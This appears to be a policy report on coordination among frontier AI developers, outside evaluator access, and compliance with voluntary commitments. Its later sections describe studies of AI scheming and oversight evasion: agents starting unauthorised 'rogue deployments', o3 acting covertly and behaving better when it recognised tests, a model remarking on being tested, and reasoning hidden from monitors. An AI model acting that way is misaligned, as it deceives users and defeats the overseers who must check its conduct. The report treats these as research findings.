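If this is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ is 1.

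| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities. When every team knows how its capabilities compare with the others', the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If it took more care than that, the second team could gain by taking less and overtaking it, so the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be on its own.

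This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of precautions. An evaluator's report that two developers are similarly capable might make both hurry, but a report that both are taking precautions could reassure them. The model does not cover the second kind of report because its teams make no agreements, though Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that agreements could help teams avoid a race to the bottom. The model also assumes a single finishing line. Askell and her co-authors point out that AI development may not have one, in which case a developer that falls behind can catch up later.

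### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood considered a similar problem during the Cold War. Neither superpower wanted to disarm first, and negotiations gave each a reason to wait for the other's concessions. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports a talk in which he argued that there was hope because the great powers, which responded to each other's build-ups, might also respond to each other's reductions.

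Osgood set out the scheme in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several of his rules. A government announces a step before taking it, describes it as part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension, and openly invites a response. It continues for a considerable time even without a response, but takes greater risks only as the other side reciprocates. Osgood also wanted each side to keep its ability to retaliate, so that no step would leave it defenceless.

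A company that concedes first can invite its rivals to do the same without demanding it. According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on the theory behind such steps, an initiative is genuine only if it comes with no demand for reciprocal action. Otherwise the other side may see it as an opening bid in a negotiation.

A developer that concedes first can limit its possible loss by moving in small steps. In the Stag Hunt, conceding everything at once risks a loss of 2 for a possible gain of 3. If the developer divides the concession into ten equal steps, the first step risks only 0.2, and it can use the rival's response to decide whether to take the next. Askell and her co-authors similarly recommend that AI developers open up to one another gradually, because this leaves less to gain by cheating at any one stage.

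The nearest historical example is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of Kennedy's speech, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests followed.

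By autumn the exchange had slowed. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose account the magazine cites, thought it had worked too well, because the Soviet Union began to offer its own initiatives and Washington feared losing control of the process. American allies also objected, and an election was approaching. Many of the concessions also required little sacrifice, since either side could later take them back. Kennedy was not deliberately testing Osgood's theory. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later.

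### What happened in the laboratory

Psychologists tested GRIT in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) reports an experiment in which 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds against an opponent that followed one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT strategy stated its general intention, announced its choices truthfully and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it. Players cooperated more with GRIT than with a strategy that lied about its choices, one that cooperated half the time, or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. GRIT's advantage disappeared near the end, when all four strategies cooperated consistently without announcements.

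A first mover is most exposed when the other player sees its choice before responding. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people choose before, after or at the same time as a simulated opponent. In all three arrangements, people cooperated more with an opponent that used GRIT than with one that cooperated half the time. The difference lasted into the final ten rounds, when the GRIT opponent no longer punished exploitation.

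The wording of the offer also made a difference. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), a simulated opponent sent some of the 48 players a note after the tenth round. One version said the sender would cooperate if the player did. The other said the sender would cooperate because that would earn both players the most points. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more.

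These results support announcing a concession without conditions, but they only partly apply to AI developers. The players had 30 rounds in which to reward or punish each other, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They were also playing for points against one opponent whose moves they could see for certain, while AI developers have several rivals, much more to lose, and limited knowledge of what happens inside other companies.

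### Making a concession believable

A rival in the Stag Hunt will follow a concession only if it expects the concession to last. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make an intention credible. Leaders sink costs when they spend money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they take a public position that their own citizens would punish them for abandoning.

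The difference affects what a developer does later. Suppose a developer spends 1 on secure offices for evaluators. This shows that it takes the plan seriously, but the money is gone whether or not it lets the evaluators stay, so the expense gives it no reason to keep its word. A public promise costs almost nothing to make. But if breaking it would lose the developer trust worth 2, the payoff from refusing while a rival accepts falls from 9 to 7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the developer does better to keep the promise as long as the rival accepts.

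A developer can tie only its own hands. Its rival may still be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and would then welcome the news that the developer will hold back. Unless the rival ties its hands too, the promise only guarantees that the rival can exploit the developer.

### The pledges of September 2026

In July, two months before any company acted, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described the problem in much the same terms. They wrote in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge raises p in the Stag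 Hunt.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access, whatever its rivals did. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. Third, international coordination would include authoritarian governments.

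Amodei's plan resembles Osgood's GRIT, whether or not he had it in mind. He announced the step publicly before Anthropic carried it out, presented it as part of a larger policy and encouraged others to join. The step also preserved Anthropic's position in the race. Embedded evaluators take up staff time and reduce secrecy, but the company can keep training models while they work. Slowing down would be a much larger sacrifice. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, Amodei said that going beyond Anthropic's own commitments would need coordination across the industry.

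Sam Altman of OpenAI responded the same day, agreeing on the need to "pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. This is the clearest case of a rival promising to match Anthropic's concession.

No other response included a comparable commitment. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from public release. Anthropic was then a major customer for Musk's data centres, so he had a commercial reason to be friendly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported the ability to slow down before the essay appeared, according to a comment by Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse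 AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited Meta's delay of its own model as evidence of care.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise is also weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI, which might have admitted evaluators without Amodei's essay. Senator Josh Hawley had recently opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Altman said that pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside the company for weeks.

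Altman also told Fortune that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, calling a sale "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety. The announcement was at most a small sunk cost, because OpenAI's chief financial officer had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027.

The Accord makes the sequence even harder to interpret. Seventeen days after the essay, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in endorsing outside audits. A president had invited them to sign, and an FTC official confirmed the agency's investigation the next day. Anthropic's influence would be easier to see if it had acted alone and its rivals had followed over several quiet months. Zuckerberg signed two weeks after dismissing an industry-wide slowdown, so it seems more likely that he was responding to the White House than to Amodei.

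A more convincing case would be a developer that matched a rival's expensive step before officials took an interest and without having had an accident of its own. It would also help to know what OpenAI would do if Anthropic dismissed its evaluators.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Seven months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. It dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) describe the change.

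Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. In the two-developer game, the careful developer would earn 3 and the public would be no safer. The new condition resembles the result in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, where the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

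Critics reply that competition is why a promise to pause was needed. A developer with a long lead can easily wait, but one with a rival close behind is the most tempted to take shortcuts on safety, and that is when the new policy releases Anthropic from the promise. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous their models had become.

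The disagreement depends on how rivals would have responded. If they would have used the pause to overtake Anthropic with less careful models, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the old pledge might have made matters worse. If they preferred to be careful as long as others were too, as in a Stag Hunt, it could have reassured them that Anthropic would not exploit their caution. The laboratory evidence supports the unconditional promise, but the players in those experiments did not risk losing a company.

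A conditional promise can still be useful if a rival can meet the condition. "We will pause if you pause" gives the rival some control over the outcome, as do the binding agreements that Han and his co-authors modelled. A rival that wants Anthropic to pause has much less control when the condition is the size of Anthropic's lead, unless the rival deliberately falls behind.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would end a close race. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to the goal, so the rival cannot count on the promise.

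In 2026, Anthropic made an unconditional promise about evaluators and a conditional one about pausing. Keeping the first would do it little harm if rivals did not follow, but pausing alone could make it lose its place at the frontier. Both decisions fit a company that expects some rivals to exploit a major concession.

### What competitors may agree

Developers that all want to slow down might still hesitate to agree to do so, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

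The antitrust risk therefore depends largely on what the developers agree to do. A shared method for testing models is a technical standard, which courts usually treat leniently if it does not shut out competitors. An agreement not to release a more capable model for six months looks much more like a limit on output. Crowell & Moring noted that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

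Good intentions are not a sufficient defence to an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was bad for safety. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

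Askell and her co-authors argue that companies can cooperate on a minimum level of safety and still compete on research, just as they compete on other products that must meet safety standards. Unlike a price war, which hurts companies but benefits their customers, a race to cut safety can hurt both. This is a good argument for allowing safety agreements, but a court would still examine how a particular agreement affected competition.

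A company that slows down or admits evaluators on its own makes no agreement, so section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. Osgood's advice to invite a response is riskier, because the FTC can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even if the rival ignores it. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for proposing an end to a price war on a conference call with analysts. A public call for outside evaluators is very different from a proposal about prices, but a chief executive who said how many months rivals should delay their models would run a greater legal risk.

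Competitors have much more freedom to jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict them all. Amodei's plan allows for this by involving governments in coordination between developers. Anthropic had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to intervene when a dangerous model is about to be deployed. A law could set the pace or let developers agree on one.

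## How much may outside evaluators see and publish?

An evaluator who sees enough to judge a developer's safety will usually also see things the developer has good reason to hide. Records of a training run may show that a model learned to deceive its testers, but they also show how the company trains its models. A report on what a monitoring system missed would inform the public, but it could also help someone misuse the model.

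In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be evidence of a model's risks, so the two sides argue over what to remove from reports.

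### When inspection is itself a danger

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described a similar problem between states in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that an enemy could use the information to attack it. Sometimes no amount of monitoring does both, and the states keep arming even though both would save money by stopping. In one case they studied, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors free to search anywhere for banned weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein's government protected itself. The three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

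The same trade-off can prevent an agreement between a developer and an evaluator. Suppose a developer gains 10 if the public believes its safety report, and the public will believe it only if an evaluator has seen at least 60% of the relevant evidence. Each percentage point of access adds 0.2 to the developer's expected losses from leaks. Access to 60% would bring expected losses of 12, which exceed the gain, so the developer refuses. Limiting access to 40% would reduce the expected losses to 8, but the public wouldn't believe the report. If the evaluators work on isolated computers under strict confidentiality agreements, and this halves the expected losses, access to 60% brings expected losses of 6 and the developer has a net gain of 4 from agreeing.

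Developers have more ways to avoid the trade-off than states do. The inspectors examining a state often work for its adversaries or share information with them. A developer can choose an evaluator that does not compete with it, let the evaluator publish a conclusion but not the evidence, and sue if the evaluator leaks. A leak is also less dangerous to a company than to a state, because losing a commercial lead does less harm than losing a war.

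The comparison with arms treaties also fails in a way that is less favourable to developers. Each state in an arms treaty risks being cheated by the other, so each has a strong interest in effective inspection. But if an evaluator misses a dangerous flaw in a model, people outside the company may suffer most of the harm. A developer therefore has a reason to protect its secrets more strictly than the public would want.

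Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the non-profit evaluator it admitted in October, includes precautions against leaks. According to Clubic, the METR team works separately even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture (the design of the networks) because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share this information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

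A model's architecture can affect its safety. Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), warn that some designs could let a model reason without putting its reasoning into words, which would make it harder to monitor. An evaluator who cannot see the design has to rely on the developer's word about whether it allows this.

### The terms developers have granted

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a particular model shortly before its release. They examined GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The 2026 arrangements also cover the company's internal work, including how it trains and monitors models that the public may never use.

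METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

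On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire develops tools for examining the internal workings of models. Apollo Research and Transluce each describe the terms of their own agreements, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's description of the agreements with METR and Goodfire.

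| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | Publication and other limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw written reasoning; private information on abilities, internal use and monitoring | No company can block the report; each can redact or anonymise its private information, or leave silently |
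| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Evaluator needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | No approval needed; evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic's highest tier (six METR staff) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and architecture | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
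| OpenAI with Apollo Research (six staff, four months) | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI with METR, first phase | Versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run, subject to agreed access and resources |
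| OpenAI with Transluce (six weeks) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful results.)

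Anthropic has given METR the broadest access in the table, but its other evaluators have much less. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" examined an Anthropic model therefore needs to know what access and publication rights they had.

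The most serious restriction on publication in OpenAI's agreements bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. A developer can use a new model inside the company for months before releasing it, and may never release it. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its users, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act. This is useful, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

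### Redactions, attestation and what an evaluator may say about its limits

A redaction right lets a developer have information removed from an evaluator's published report. Redactions need not weaken the report much if the evaluator can say that something is missing and how much it matters. METR stated near the start of its 2026 report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

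METR also acknowledged the weaknesses of this statement. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to encourage comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety, so a customer would learn little from the report about which was most careful.

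Each company could leave the exercise until it approved the use of its private information. METR prepared a private report for each company before asking for this approval, so a company could have read its assessment and then withdrawn. Readers would have seen a report on the remaining companies without learning that another had left. The more often companies with poor results use such a right, the safer the industry looks in the published report.

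Even so, these terms were better than those of some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit reports to companies for review and approval. In 2026 the companies had no right to stop publication. They received a courtesy draft a week before the planned date, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

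This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and an evaluator that published office rumours would soon lose credibility. But attestation gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Sophisticated readers might treat a refusal to attest as bad news, as the buyers in Grossman's apple example would, but experiments by Jin and her colleagues suggest that many readers would not.

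Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's consent to it as essential. Transluce has a similar right, and will report which access it requested and whether OpenAI approved or declined it. Such reporting discourages unreasonable refusals, because OpenAI knows the public will hear of them. But when an evaluator honestly reports that it could not check something, people outside the company still know no more about the danger.

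Publication can harm a company even when the evaluator finds no misconduct. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised fears that the leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people called for new regulation. Other developers deciding how much to let evaluators publish almost certainly noticed this reaction.

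### Did OpenAI provide employee-like access?

OpenAI's November agreements do not provide the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce, which signed one of them, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

In October, METR had set out a fuller account of what evaluators need. It asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), this included training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive"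 than METR had proposed.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in how evaluators may talk to staff. OpenAI pre-approves the employees whom Apollo's team may consult. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager's decision would therefore have to raise it with the company's knowledge. Anthropic, according to Clubic, encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

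Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators can ask for a document only if they know or suspect it exists.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the evaluators examine, or set such different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the agreements support its main point. Still, any company that admitted outsiders to its most sensitive systems would want some restrictions like the ones in these agreements. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible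 or poses a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation is new and has no agreed standards. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. She said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could obtain statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", including those she considered most important for assessing current safety claims.

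That is a fair defence of the agreements as a first step, and it has some support, because Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. But the defence does not show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. OpenAI said in its announcement that the assessments supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he reads this as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. He still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody had forced it to.

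Under the Accord, an outsider need only assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so the November agreements could satisfy it. Altman's promise was more demanding. As of 4 December, OpenAI does not seem to have provided the access he promised, and it has not said when it will.

"Employee-like" access is also not enough for a good arrangement. Employees may see a great deal but usually cannot publish any of it without permission. An evaluator with the same access and duty of confidentiality could help the company fix problems but could not tell the public what it found. The highest tier of Anthropic's scheme is valuable because it combines broad access with a right to publish.

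### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

The best evidence on how much an auditor's dependence on its client distorts its reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to the new system for two years. The remaining factories went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

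- Random assignment decided which auditor visited each factory.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured some of the same emissions again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Out of 100 such factories, auditors would have passed 93. Even if the seven they failed were all over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 they passed, or 56%. The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a passing report, because the share of factories over the limit was nearly as high among those that passed as among all factories.

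Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied between factories), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

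AI developers could copy parts of this system, for example by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign evaluators from a list of qualified organisations. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests. But the researchers tested the four changes together, so their results do not show how well random assignment or central payment would work alone. Pollution auditors also measured emissions against a numerical limit, whereas AI evaluators often have to judge whether an argument about a model's safety is convincing, so a second team's disagreement would not prove that the first team was dishonest.

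A developer with secrets to protect would be reluctant to open its systems to an evaluator it had not chosen, particularly one that also worked for a rival. An independent body could let developers object to particular evaluators on security grounds, as long as the body decided whether each objection was justified. OpenAI has the right to approve Transluce's staff, so it decides for itself whether its objections are justified.

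Several of the current evaluators avoid direct payment. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its assessment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR's policy is not to accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that companies had given it computing credits for research. Clubic reports that Anthropic expects its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company and to own no shares in it.

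Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has commercial ties that are harder to reconcile with this standard. It belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture sells services built on Claude and benefits when more companies adopt it, so Faculty has more to lose from a damaging report than METR does. This does not mean that Faculty's engineers will hide what they find.

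Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like technical assistance than an audit. Goodfire will analyse models during training so that OpenAI's researchers can find faults and improve alignment. Mowshowitz says this resembles contract work. He also cites a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. OpenAI could learn a lot from the work, but customers and governments should not count it as independent verification.

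An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models, and the developer can replace the evaluator. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this was one reason it offered silent exits and objected only to fairly serious redactions in its 2026 exercise.

Some researchers want to test models without a developer's invitation. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the idea. This safe harbour would let critics whom no company would select examine products already on the market. It would not help them study training records or unreleased models, so it could supplement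 embedded evaluation but not replace it.

### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

One limit of testing a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does is that even an independent evaluator can miss rare failures. If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. A developer whose agents carried out a million similar tasks a month might still see nearly 1,000 failures.

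The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence against this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly withholding information from users. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But its written reasoning often showed that it recognised it was being tested, and it acted covertly less often when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this recognition rather than from a general change in behaviour.

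This can make a good result almost impossible to interpret. In early 2026 Apollo examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found no egregious misconduct. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

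Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They also recommend giving auditors information about how the company built the model, such as training data, code and documentation. An auditor could then check whether several kinds of evidence agree, but might still miss a hidden problem because researchers understand the internal workings of large models poorly.

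The claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI show why this matters. One is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, which good behaviour in a test cannot establish. Training data and records of what the company corrected can provide direct evidence. Another is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and checking this requires records of real work. Apollo will also examine whether OpenAI could detect reasoning about subversion, because if it could not, a lack of warnings from the monitoring system would be weak evidence that no such reasoning had occurred.

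Access to records helps only if evaluators have time to study them. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave two METR researchers and one from another non-profit two days on site, then invited them back, for six days in total. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

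## Have developers kept their promises to governments?

The most detailed check on any of these agreements found public evidence for little more than half of what the companies had promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

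### How the scoring worked

The White House text contains eight commitments but does not define what counts as keeping them. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

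Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call 76% substantial agreement, but some of it could be chance. Companies earned about half of all the points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises. A commitment to "protecting children", for example, could mean stopping a model from generating abuse images or monitoring how young children use it.

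The table works through Anthropic's score and gives the average for all 16 companies.

| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Average of all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 2 of 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | 92% |
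| Report publicly on models | 7 of 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| **Total** | **24 of 30 (80%)** | **53%** |

Anthropic lost a point on model weights because its safety policy described tools for managing access without specifying that only staff who needed the weights could access them. It lost two more points on research on societal risks because the researchers found no evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety team or advanced privacy.

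The researchers gave Anthropic all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images because the company made no models that produce them. If that commitment were excluded, Anthropic would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%, level with Google.

### The best and worst kept promises

The same rule explains much of the 92% average for marking AI-generated content. Half of the 16 companies made no relevant models and received full marks. The other eight still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment, and most of them followed an industry standard for labelling the origin of images and recordings. Of those eight, only Apple scored zero.

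Protection of model weights came last, though the study reports two different scores for it. The preprint, which is the fuller version and the one used in the table, gives 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The conference version by Wang and colleagues has the same discrepancy, and its abstract also gives the overall average as 54%. The two scores for weight security appear to differ because of Palantir, a data analysis company. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for this commitment, but the grid of scores gives it all three. The score is 17% if Palantir gets zero points and 23% if it gets three. Weight security is the worst result either way, and the overall average would change by less than one percentage point.

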